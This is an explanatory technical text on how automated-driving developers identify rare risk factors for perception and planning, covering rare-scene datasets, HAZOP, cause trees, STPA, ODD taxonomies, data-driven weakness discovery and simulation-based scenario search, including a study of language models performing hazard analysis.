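Datasets of rare scenes let researchers compare many models on the same cases, whereas recalls reveal individual failures. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 1,500 real scenes for *CODA*, each with about four unusual objects, such as a dog crossing the street. They tested standard detectors trained on large driving datasets and scored them by average recall, which is the share of objects found, averaged over several thresholds for how much the predicted box must overlap the true one. No detector exceeded 12.8%. The detectors missed some objects, and many others belonged to classes they had never learned to report, but the score does not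 separate these two causes.

Newer datasets also score driving, since detecting an object is only part of the task. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations that Waymo estimates make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Human raters score possible paths through each scene from 0 to 10, and a model earns a high score if its planned path is close to one they rated highly. Poutine, a vision-language model, won the dataset's 2025 competition with a score of 7.99 on the test scenes. An earlier version scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, almost the same as the path the human driver took.

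A gap that small does not show that models handle rare situations about as well as people do. The score is an average, so good paths in most scenes can offset dangerous ones in a few. The model also plans only a few seconds of driving from a fixed recording, where nothing reacts to its choices. A car that stops for a school bus but sets off ten seconds too early could still score perfectly on the first five seconds.

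### Whether more driving data solves the problem

More data helps with situations that developers have already identified. Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that general-purpose models performed poorly on *ROADWork*, their dataset of American construction zones. Training on the dataset raised average precision for objects in construction zones by 26.2 points. However, the researchers had deliberately searched for these scenes, and the same number of hours of ordinary driving would have contained far fewer.

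The main argument against relying on data is that driving has a long tail, a very large number of situations that are each very rare. Koopman (2018) argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* that if failures come from such a tail, a developer who repeatedly test-drives a vehicle and fixes the failures found may never reach acceptable safety. Each fix removes a problem that would rarely have occurred again, and many others remain.

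A calculation with invented figures illustrates the point. Suppose there are 1,000 types of situation that each occur once every 10 million kilometres, and 10,000 types that each occur once every 100 million. If they occur independently, the chance that a fleet has never met a given type is:

chance of no encounter = exp(−distance driven / average distance between occurrences)

| Fleet distance | Commoner types never met | Rarer types never met | Average distance to the next new type |
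|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million km | 368 | 9,048 | 7,900 km |
| 100 million km | 0 | 3,679 | 27,200 km |

Ten times as much driving makes new types of situation only about 3.5 times rarer. If there were also 100,000 types that each occurred once in a billion kilometres, new types would become only 1.8 times rarer. Whether more driving is worthwhile therefore depends on how many rare types exist, which developers have to estimate from the types they have met so far. The calculation also overstates the benefit of more driving, because it assumes that meeting a situation once is enough to learn it.

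Developers reasonably reply that a car does not need to have encountered every situation, as long as it can notice that something is wrong and then slow down, stop or ask for help. A sofa and a fallen tree require the same response, so a few safe reactions may cover thousands of types of situation. Fleets also learn faster than individual drivers. After one event in smoke, for example, Zoox updated the software in all its cars within a month. Developers can also add generated scenes for events that no car has recorded.

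The 2026 cases only partly support this reply. Waymo's car detected the flood and slowed down but did not stop. In Austin, the car stopped and requested guidance but received the wrong answer. Stopping is also not always safe, since a stationary car can block a fire engine or stand in a fast lane.

Waymo also points to its overall record, and Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Human drivers do make the same mistakes, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January had no Waymo system. But a crash rate is a poor measure of these failures, because it leaves out any that cause no collision, however often they happen. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour in its 2025 recall or from the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026.

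A software update can also make a car worse at handling a situation it previously handled well. Waymo's cars had encountered school buses without this fault before August 2025, and a software update introduced it. To catch such regressions before release, developers have to repeat their tests of rare situations after every update.

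## Listing risk factors through expert analysis

Developers need a list of rare situations to repeat their tests of them after every update. Experts usually start this list because they can name conditions that no car has recorded yet. When experts brainstorm freely, they may name only what they have already seen, so safety engineers use procedures that take the experts through the system or its surroundings piece by piece.

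### Guide words

The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1970s. In a HAZOP, a team divides a system into parts, chooses the properties (parameters) that describe each part, and combines every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve whose parameter is flow. The guide words "too much" lead the team to ask what happens if the valve lets too much through.

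The standard guide words do not fit the tasks of an automated vehicle, so teams have to adapt them. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), there is no systematic method for this, and the result depends heavily on the analysts' skill and teamwork.

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied the procedure to computer vision. They divided the path that information takes from a scene to the computer into seven locations: light sources, the medium (such as air), single objects, relations between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They described these locations with 52 parameters. They also added ten guide words for space and time, such as "close" and "faster", to the seven standard ones.

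This gave 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. At least three people interpreted every location, then compared and discussed their results. Nine computer vision experts spent a year on the work and produced 947 entries. Some combinations produced several entries. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, for example, "more" applied to the number of light sources leads to an overexposed image, but also to a scene with too few shadows, which can confuse an algorithm that relies on them. Other combinations produced no entries. For example, "close" has no meaning for the camera's electronics.

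To test the list, six experts applied it to stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras. They judged 289 entries relevant and 552 irrelevant, and could not decide on the other 106 from the images alone. They then searched three datasets for the 289 relevant hazards. They found 76, about a quarter, in street scenes from KITTI, and 57 and 34 in two indoor datasets. Effects of the medium, the sensor and multiple light sources were largely missing from all three.

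The experts also marked where each hazard appeared in the images. Six stereo algorithms made between 1.05 and 2.23 times as many errors in the marked areas as in the images as a whole. A later study with nine algorithms, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel and colleagues, 2017), also found that frames with listed hazards tended to be more difficult. The experts can therefore recognise what makes an image difficult, but neither result shows that their list is complete. The six algorithms in the first study were also hand-written, so a trained detector might fail on different hazards. The checklist has since grown to more than 1,000 entries.

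### Extending the list to LiDAR

A second sensor helps little if the same conditions degrade both. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023), Zendel, Huemer and colleagues therefore looked for shared factors, which are risk factors that weaken several sensors or components at once. They added the laser emitter to the model as a new location, along with parameters for how a LiDAR combines single measurements into a point cloud. Five experts produced 136 entries and linked each to an entry in the earlier stereo vision list. For example, a very dark object shows no texture or shading in the camera image and returns no laser signal.

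They then checked A2D2, Audi's public driving dataset. Image classifiers searched about 41,000 frames for three camera problems and selected 3,455. People inspected the point clouds that matched those frames.

| Camera problem | Frames selected | LiDAR also degraded | Of these, severely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 228 (8%) | 4 |
| Particles in the air | 639 | 426 (67%) | 181 |
| Underexposure | 125 | 52 (42%) | 14 |

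Most of the overexposed frames merely contained bright sky, where a LiDAR has nothing to measure. Many of the particle frames showed spray from cars on wet motorways, and the point clouds had gaps where the road and the vehicles should have been. When annotators disagreed about a frame, they recorded the lower severity, so the table may understate the problem. The table also leaves out any frame the classifiers missed.

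Laboratory tests confirmed one of the listed risk factors. The LiDAR produced significant artefacts at distances up to 2.2 metres, although its manual gave a minimum working distance of one metre.

### Cause trees

HAZOP works forwards from a deviation to its consequences, while a fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. The analyst writes the event at the top, adds its immediate causes, joins them with AND or OR, and repeats this for each cause until no further division makes sense. In an example from Zendel and colleagues, a car hits the one in front if it is going too fast and does not brake enough.

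In *Towards Serious Perception Sensor Simulation for Safety Validation of Automated Driving*, Linnhoff, Rosenberger and colleagues (2021) use a related tree to decide which effects a simulated sensor must reproduce. Their Perception Sensor Collaborative Effect and Cause Tree (PerCollECT) combines chains of cause and effect from many contributors. Experts then rate the relevance of each chain in a table, which records why a simulation includes or omits an effect. The PerCollECT project has published trees for LiDAR, radar, camera and ultrasonic sensors that teams can build on.

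Ordinary fault trees treat a cause as either present or absent, and the usual calculations assume that basic causes occur independently. Weather violates both assumptions, because a road can be slightly wet and rain often comes with poor light. *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025) proposes addressing this with fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be true to a degree. Engineers can also convert an expert's tree into a Bayesian network and test it against data.

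### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, looks at commands and feedback instead of components. It has four steps:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. It draws the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
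3. For each command, it asks whether harm could follow if the command is missing, comes when it should not, comes too early or too late, or ends too soon or lasts too long.
4. It looks for reasons why this could happen, such as wrong feedback.

In the Austin school bus cases, a team using STPA would treat "stay stopped" as a command and ask whether it could end too soon, which leads directly to the hazard of a car driving off while children are boarding. The team would also include the remote assistant in Michigan in the control structure, as a source of feedback that could be wrong. A team that applied guide words only to a camera would miss the assistant. However, a team using STPA may stop at "the camera gives wrong feedback" without identifying the optical causes, which a HAZOP covers in detail.

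### ODD taxonomies

An ODD taxonomy is a tree of terms for the conditions in which a vehicle drives. BSI published one in 2020 as PAS 1883, and ISO followed in 2023 with ISO 34503. Both have three main branches: scenery (such as road types and surfaces), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (such as traffic). Developers use the terms to define where a system may drive, and they can also go through the tree and ask whether each entry would raise the system's error rate.

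A widely used alternative from the German research project PEGASUS has six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) sorted risk factors for radar into six such layers and added a level for the sensor. Its sources included expert knowledge, test drives, standards, and Tesla and Volvo owner's manuals.

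A taxonomy helps only if it is detailed enough. In *Tests and Audit Requirements*, Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues outline the ODD of a French driverless shuttle. It covers all weather, with light and intense rain as examples, and lighting conditions by day and night. These terms would not prompt anyone to think of a low sun. More detail helps up to a point, but Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify an ODD completely, because the combinations are practically infinite at the pixel level. They recommend using the ODD to plan data collection and relying on varied real driving to capture the details it leaves out.

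An ODD also does not specify what the vehicle has to do in each condition. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) therefore combines the six layers with 21 behaviours, such as changing lanes or braking in an emergency. Each pairing gives a family of test scenarios, for example a lane change in rain at 105 km/h. The behaviour matters because a wet road affects emergency braking more than it affects stopping at a red light seen from far away.

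### One example: low sun on a wet road

Suppose a car drives towards a low sun just after a shower, and a pedestrian stands in its lane 50 metres ahead. Five of the sample entries that Zendel and colleagues printed apply to this scene:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Applied to the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The sun overexposes whatever it lights |
| Object, reflectance | As well as | The road is both dull and shiny, and the glare disturbs recognition |
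| Objects, reflectance | Close | The detector takes a mirror image in the road for a real object |
| Optics, aperture | Where else | Reflections inside the lens look like an object |
| Electronics, exposure | Less | The camera shortens its exposure, and dark areas lose detail |

The LiDAR list also includes bright light that saturates the sensor and mirror-like surfaces that distort the response. HAZOP thus identifies mechanisms for both misses and false positives and shows that the two sensors may fail together, but each entry describes only a single deviation.

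A cause tree shows which conditions must coincide. Here is a small one for the missed pedestrian:

- Glare covers the pedestrian in the image. This requires a low sun AND a car heading towards it AND either the sun itself or its reflection close to the pedestrian in the image.
- OR the pedestrian is too dark. This requires enough glare to shorten the exposure AND a pedestrian whose shaded side faces the camera.

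The tree also leads to a calculation. On a flat, smooth, wet road, the sun's reflection appears as far below the horizon as the sun stands above it, so:

distance to the reflection = camera height / tangent of the sun's elevation

For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the sun's reflection lies about 4 metres ahead when the sun is at 20 degrees, 16 metres at 5 degrees and 40 metres at 2 degrees. It reaches the feet of the pedestrian at 50 metres when the sun is at 1.6 degrees. Asphalt is rough and spreads the reflection into a long streak, so the danger begins when the sun is higher than this. Even so, a test with the sun at 20 degrees, or behind the car, would probably miss the problem.

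The ODD taxonomy lists measurable terms alongside related conditions. Sun elevation and direction are listed under illumination, so a team considering sun from ahead also finds sun from the side. "Wet" is listed under road surface, with standing water and ice. The team may also notice that an ODD that excludes rainfall still allows driving on a road that is wet from an earlier shower. However, illumination and road surface are in different main branches, so a team that works through the taxonomy entry by entry considers the sun and the wet road separately.

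### The analysis sheet

Once a team has a list, it has to record what each condition could do to a particular function. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, demonstrate this with the emergency brake of a driverless test robot that uses four LiDARs. They start from a simple ODD, a dry one-way road in clear weather with a stationary object at the end. They add one triggering condition from a database, ask developers and other experts which stage it affects (sensing, perception software, decision or actuation), and fill in a row of the sheet. These three rows come from their example:

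| Triggering condition | Cause | Consequence | Severity | Exposure | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow, visibility below 500 m | The LiDARs' range becomes too short | Collision, because the robot cannot stop in time | S2 | E1 | Add radar |
| Heavy fog, visibility below 200 m | Fog particles look like objects | Braking for a false object | S1 | E2 | Better software, other sensor types |
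| Heavy rain, over 7.6 mm per hour | Wet asphalt lengthens the stopping distance | Collision, because the robot cannot stop in time | S2 | E1 | Detect rain and brake earlier |

Severity runs from S0 (none) to S3 (high). Exposure, which is how often a vehicle encounters the condition in operation, runs from E1 (very rarely) to E4 (often). ISO 26262 also rates controllability, the chance that somebody can prevent the harm. The robot has no driver, so the researchers assumed the worst class, C3, throughout.

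The rain row is about the brakes, not the LiDARs. The robot starts braking when an object comes closer than this distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

In this formula, v is the speed, ρ the response time, a the highest acceleration during that time and b the braking deceleration. With the paper's values (50 km/h, 1 second, 2 and 5 metres per second squared), d is 40 metres. If wet asphalt halved the deceleration, the robot could need up to 65 metres to stop, but the software would still not brake until the distance fell to 40 metres.

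A sheet records the experts' reasoning, so others can challenge it. Its ratings do not transfer easily between regions. Heavy snow, for example, may deserve E1 in one region and E3 in another. In this first round, the researchers added only one condition to each scenario to make the origin of each hazard clear. A low sun and a wet road would therefore get separate rows, and nobody would rate the combination.

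### The York proposal

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, set out a way to include combinations of factors from the start. The position paper, led by the University of York, pairs a list of camera noise factors with situation coverage, a method that divides the operating conditions into a grid and checks how many cells the engineers have addressed.

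First, the engineers take an existing list of 30 noise factors and keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels. They give each remaining factor two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high" for a scratched lens, and note which factors tend to occur together. Next, they combine the states within each of five groups:

| Group | Example | Situations in the grid |
|---|---|---|
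| Differences between individual cameras | Lens shape | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Scratches, obstructions | 108 |
| Environment | Low light, extreme temperature | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

Finally, they link every row of a grid to a safety requirement. For example, under the conditions in a given row, a detector 50 metres from a crossing must find the pedestrians on or near it and locate them correctly. This replaces a vague demand for robustness with specific requirements that engineers can test one by one.

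The grids contain 252 situations, a manageable number because they never combine factors from different groups. Combining all five groups would give 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24, or about 80.6 million. However, no row covers low sun on a scratched lens, even though the scratch scatters sunlight across the image, because scratched lenses are in the usage group and saturated sensors are in the environment group. The underlying list also omits surface reflections that create ghost objects, so it misses part of the wet-road example.

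The filter removes factors that only delay or drop frames, because they do not alter image content. Such factors can still be dangerous, as the frozen camera showed. The researchers describe the expert consultation as illustrative. They test no detector and leave the problem of scale to future work.

### Starting from the limits of neural networks

Every method so far begins with the vehicle or its surroundings. Pavlitska and colleagues begin with five general limits of neural networks and ask what hazard each could cause in a vehicle at Level 3 or 4:

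| Limit | Hazard | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The network misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | Reliable detection in varied and new scenes |
| Efficiency | The result comes too late to brake or steer | Results within a deadline |
| Explainability | Engineers cannot find hidden weaknesses | Traceable failures |
| Plausibility | False obstacles trigger a wrong manoeuvre | Plausibility checks on the output |
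| Robustness | Manipulated inputs cause a misclassification | Resistance to manipulation |

Each hazard was rated for severity, exposure and controllability. Expert analysis identifies problems that lists of weather and road conditions omit, such as a network that computes too slowly. It can also suggest remedies. On a wet road, for example, a car's reflection appears to lie below the road surface, so a plausibility check could reject it.

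A limit such as "lack of generalisation" is an insufficiency rather than a risk factor, so a test engineer cannot use it to choose which roads to drive on. The hazard table covers robustness only against deliberate attacks, so it has no separate row for ordinary sensor noise. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts.

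Abrecht and colleagues, at Bosch, similarly list 14 "safety concerns" about the open world, the data, the network and its evaluation. They argue that engineers must know the source of an error before they can choose a remedy, since two detectors may miss the same stop sign for different reasons. A list of concerns is also easier to reuse across projects than a list of remedies, because remedies depend on the system.

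### Why a list is not enough

Even with a perfect list of risk factors, testing each one alone would leave most combinations untested. Ten factors with four levels each, such as no, light, moderate and heavy rain, give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per simulation, running them all would take almost two years, and an eleventh factor with four levels would increase that to almost eight years.

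A common compromise is to cover every combination of levels for each pair of factors at least once. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and with four levels per factor, each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so there are 45 × 16 = 720 combinations to cover. Each test sets all ten factors and therefore covers 45 combinations. At least 720 / 45 = 16 tests are needed, but some combinations inevitably repeat, so in practice it takes roughly 30. Designed experiments use similarly small sets of tests to measure the effect of each factor.

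Covering all pairs would put a low sun and a wet road together in at least one test, but that test might not also include a scratched lens. Ten factors with four levels each form 120 groups of three, and each group has 4³ = 64 combinations of levels, which makes 7,680 triples. Thirty tests can cover at most 30 × 120 = 3,600 of them, less than half. How much this matters depends on how often three conditions together cause a failure that no two of them cause, and a list of factors does not show how often that happens.

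The calculation also depends on the ten factors being the right ones. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) lists six kinds of condition for testing robustness, including sensor noise, poor light and partial occlusion, but says it is difficult to show that such a list is complete. A list also cannot cover every future change in the world. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets and which a detector would generally classify as pedestrians.

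### Disagreement among experts

The methods handle disagreement differently. *CV-HAZOP* counted a combination as meaningful if even one contributor could interpret it, which makes the list long but keeps unusual ideas. The annotators of the A2D2 frames instead settled disagreements by choosing the lower severity. The *CV-HAZOP* rule is safer for listing candidates, because later tests can remove a harmless entry but cannot restore one that the team has dropped.

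For *SAFARI*, a collection of 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two safety engineers independently reviewed every case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. Both had trained on the same definitions and borderline cases, and both were reviewing existing analyses, so two teams that each listed risk factors from scratch would probably agree less. Comparing the two teams' lists would also give a rough estimate of how many factors both had missed, because if the lists overlapped only slightly, many factors would probably be absent from both.

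### Language models as analysts

Wu and colleagues used the same collection to test whether language models can do this work. In all 3,000 cases, a car produces drive force unintentionally, while the traffic, weather and road layout vary. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rate exposure, severity and controllability. These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how strict the safety requirements are. Cases rated below A need only ordinary quality management.

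The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, with scores of up to 1.00. Wu and colleagues conclude that models often write plausible hazard descriptions, but in their tests the best model scored only 0.20 out of 1 for reproducing the experts' chain of causes. Models often left out slippery surfaces, bends, poor visibility or surrounding traffic, which a list of risk factors should contain. In one case, the experts described a collision on a downhill road with a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance. The paper's summary of that case does not mention a slope, so the model may not have had that information.

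The models did worse at rating risk. Their best F1 score for the ASIL, averaged over the classes, was 0.261. A simple set of fixed rules scored 0.171, which beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the share of cases from classes A to C that they wrongly placed below A, a dangerous error, from 14.9% to 41.0%.

This evidence bears only indirectly on lists of risk factors. The models received a finished scenario, so they did not have to think of new conditions, and the malfunction was in the drive system, not perception. Stronger models have also appeared since. A direct test would be to give a model the 52 parameters and 17 guide words and compare its entries with those of the nine experts. Because the *CV-HAZOP* list is public and may be in the models' training data, the comparison would need an unpublished list.

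## Finding unlisted risk factors in data and simulation

Developers can also look for what a model's errors have in common, which may reveal conditions that nobody had listed. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. One of its aims is to turn unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, which engineers can then test and remedy. Recorded data can help if a car has already encountered the condition, and simulation can produce situations that no car has recorded.

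### Testing the experts' model against LiDAR data

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, describe a Bosch method for finding causes missing from the experts' list. They applied it to a neural network that detects objects with four roof-mounted LiDARs, using data mostly from European highways.

The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each effect has a table with its probability under every combination of its causes. The method has six steps:

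1. Experts draw the network. Here, occlusion, reflection and truncation (part of the object lies outside the field of view) lead to missed objects. Weather affects the road surface and the light, which both affect reflection.
2. A program learns the probabilities by counting. If 1,000 training objects share a combination of causes and the detector missed 20 of them, the probability of a miss is 2%.
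3. For each test object, the program looks up the probability of what actually happened. It then calculates the p-value, which is the share of training objects whose outcomes were at least as improbable. A p-value below 5% makes the object surprising.
4. The program flags a scene if more than 5% of its objects are surprising.
5. Experts inspect the flagged scenes. They either name a possible new cause or attribute the scene to chance.
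6. They add the new cause to the network, relearn the probabilities and count the flagged scenes again. If the number falls, the new cause helps to explain the errors, but the experts make the final decision.

As an invented example, suppose the detector misses 2% of fully visible cars without reflections, and only 3% of all training objects had an outcome this improbable. Each missed car of this kind then has a p-value of 3%. If four of a scene's 20 objects are such missed cars, 20% of its objects are surprising and the program flags the scene. In a scene with fewer than 20 objects, one chance miss of this kind is enough to push the share of surprising objects above the 5% limit.

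On average, the program flagged 3.68% of the test scenes. The two experts inspected 62 scenes flagged for missed objects and saw a possible new cause in 33 of them. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, 20 times each. They also noticed cars loaded on a trailer and errors in the labels. Adee and colleagues then tested three of the suggestions, and also tried removing truncation from the original network:

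| Change to the network | Flagged for | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Missed objects | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Add vehicle activity (parked, stopped, moving) | Missed objects | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Add driving context (highway or urban) | Missed objects | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
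| Remove truncation | Missed objects | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

Traffic density is linked to occlusion because vehicles hide one another in dense traffic. It also helped to explain missed objects in a network that already included occlusion, so the experts drew arrows from traffic density to both occlusion and missed objects. They could not reach a conclusion about urban driving because the data contained only 863 urban points, compared with 199,645 from highways.

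The 24.5% is the improvement in the network's fit to the data, not the share of misses caused by dense traffic. Measuring the size of the effect takes a separate experiment. Adee and colleagues also concede that a missing third variable could explain the apparent effect of traffic density. For example, if the densest traffic was recorded in rain, the rain might have caused some of the misses.

### Searching for groups with high error

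Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, searches a test set for groups of images or objects with an unusually high error rate and describes each group in words. Developers can use a description such as "occluded pedestrians in dark clothing" to decide what kind of data to collect next.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, applied this to pedestrians in two road datasets. They cut each pedestrian out of the image and had CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, label the person's age, gender, skin colour and clothing colour, and whether the picture was blurry. A search program then examined every label and every pair of labels, and ranked the groups by this score:

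score = 0.95 × (group error − overall error) / overall error − 0.05 × (all objects − group size) / group size

The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small groups. The table shows two of the five weakest groups for each model, with error rates corrected for mistakes in the labels:

| Dataset and model | Overall error | Largest group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k, Faster R-CNN | 5.7% | 12.6% error, 34% of pedestrians | 22.1% error, 14% of pedestrians |
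| Cityscapes, SETR | 1.5% | 5.9% error, 13% of pedestrians | 10.5% error, 9% of pedestrians |

The weak groups often involved skin colour, clothing colour and occlusion, which only BDD100k has labels for. Many BDD100k images show night scenes, and many Cityscapes images are grey. Such descriptions are correlations, so dark clothing may partly be a proxy for poor light.

The penalty for small groups makes rare risk factors hard to find. The worst group in BDD100k scores about 2.4. A group with the same error rate but only 1% of the pedestrians would score −2.2, and the search excludes groups smaller than 1%. Urban driving makes up 0.4% of the Bosch data, so the search would exclude it no matter how many objects the detector missed there.

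Wrong labels also hide weaknesses, because they mix the groups. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate the true error rate from the observed ones:

corrected error = (E₁ × p₂ − E₂ × (1 − p₁)) / (p₁ + p₂ − 1)

E₁ is the observed error rate of the group and E₂ that of everyone else, while p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct labels in each. These shares were estimated by checking 60 samples per label. In BDD100k, 76% of the "dark clothing" labels and 81% of the "bright clothing" labels were correct. In an invented example with observed error rates of 10% for dark and 5% for bright clothing, the corrected rates are 12.1% and 3.3%, so the gap grows from 5 to 8.8 percentage points.

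The formula assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to CLIP's, which the researchers found is not always true. They also tested the formula on celebrity portraits, for which correct labels exist. A model failed to recognise 69% of the women wearing hats as people. CLIP's labels gave an error rate of only 38%, which the formula raised to 61%.

This method can find an unexpected combination, but only of properties that someone chose in advance. The researchers also removed small pedestrians because size would have dominated the search. The results therefore do not cover most distant pedestrians. Other methods group images that a neural network represents similarly. They could in principle find a property that nobody had thought of, but their groups are often hard to interpret. On the celebrity portraits, one such method, DOMINO, put 64% of the model's misses into a single group, which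 is too broad to suggest a remedy.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) uses language models to propose the groups instead. One model lists conditions that might cause errors, using general knowledge and descriptions of the images. A second model scores how well each object matches each condition, from 0 to 1. The program keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the score rises. The conditions can include relationships that simple labels cannot express, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" or a dumpster that resembles a truck.

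On a benchmark that includes 3,769 KITTI images, the method produced 102 groups, 74% of which matched a weakness that experts had defined. HiBug2, which combines simple labels, produced 3,666 groups, and 36% of them matched one. Zhang and colleagues had three researchers define the weaknesses and then replaced all other model errors with correct answers. The benchmark therefore does not measure whether the method finds weaknesses that experts overlooked.

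The method also discarded "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. Distance clearly raises the miss rate in other studies, so a discarded condition may still be a risk factor. But the groups were useful for retraining. Retraining with more weight on bicycles partly hidden by people raised average precision for bicycles in general photographs from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after retraining on all bicycle images without this weighting.

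Similar searches work for path planning. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) turns each construction-site scene where planning failed into a graph of objects and their relationships. A program groups the failures by recurring parts of these graphs, and people then describe what each group has in common.

### Deriving operating conditions from data

A condition missing from the recordings cannot appear in a high-error group. Developers can look for such gaps by comparing the planned ODD with the conditions they have recorded. Experts usually write an ODD as a list of terms and ranges, which can hide missing combinations. Suppose a fleet has driven at up to 130 km/h and in rain of up to 10 mm per hour, but always slowly in heavy rain. A table of ranges would include 130 km/h in the heaviest rain.

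Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from the recordings instead. Each recorded condition becomes a point in a space with one axis per parameter, such as speed or rainfall. Every point has an affinity of 1 at its own position, which fades towards 0 with distance. For any new condition, the method combines the affinities a₁ to aₙ from all the points:

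affinity = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

If two recorded points contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition is inside the ODD if its combined affinity reaches a threshold. The researchers used held-out recordings to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of genuine conditions, such as 10%. Engineers can also mark conditions that must stay outside the ODD, and the method narrows the influence of nearby points until it excludes the marked conditions.

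Christensen and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, tested the method on aircraft collision avoidance, where they knew the correct ODD. For the vertical part of the system, they used 622,110 recorded states. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the ODD, but with the 10% setting it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the ODD, because the recordings had not reached the rest. In another test, they deliberately left a region out of the data. The smallest convex shape around the remaining data wrongly included 54.7% of the points in that region, compared with 4.2% for the new method. Marking the region's points as outside reduced the new method's figure to 0.55%.

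A car developer could use the resulting map to find combinations that need testing, such as high speed in heavy rain. The map shows where data are dense, so a dangerous condition stays inside the ODD if the recordings contain it. The map also has no axis for anything the car did not record. If the data omit the sun's direction, the map will not show that every drive took place with the sun behind the car. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the method as a supplement to expert knowledge.

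### Searching in simulation

A simulator can create combinations of conditions that are missing from the data, but random scenarios rarely cause a failure once a system works reasonably well. Search methods instead use the result of each simulation to choose the next scenario.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, built such a search with two language models that run on a laptop. They tested a simulated robot in a circular room, which had to visit numbered tiles in the right order without hitting obstacles. A trained model steered the robot using a simple LiDAR with seven beams. The search works as a loop:

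1. The first language model receives a description of the room, the robot and the safety requirements, and writes four scenarios as lists of coordinates.
2. The second language model criticises each scenario, and the first revises it. The researchers used two different models because a single one tended to approve its own work.
3. The simulator runs each scenario 50 times.
4. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or reaches less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise it writes something different from its recent attempts.

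Hodge and colleagues express a safety requirement, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, as a value g that is negative when the requirement is violated. A scenario is a triggering condition if g < 0 at any moment during the run. For example, if the robot must stay 0.5 metres from every obstacle and passes one at 0.3 metres, g is −0.2 metres. Unlike in ISO 21448, the whole scenario counts as the triggering condition, so people still have to work out which part of it caused the violation. The researchers also treat running out of time as a safety risk because they assume a stuck robot may eventually hit something.

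The written descriptions of the worst scenarios were compared to find the cause. Two of the three worst had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, and these led to 89 and 144 collisions in 50 runs each. A language model described another scenario as challenging because obstacles blocked the most direct routes, but the robot completed all 50 runs without a collision. Scenarios therefore need to be run to check whether they are difficult.

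The robot failed more often in the 512 scenarios generated by the language model than in either of two sets of 512 random ones. Crowding probably explains part of the difference, because the generated scenarios usually had the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while these numbers varied in the random sets. Random scenarios with ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison. The random sets covered more of the room, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both approaches.

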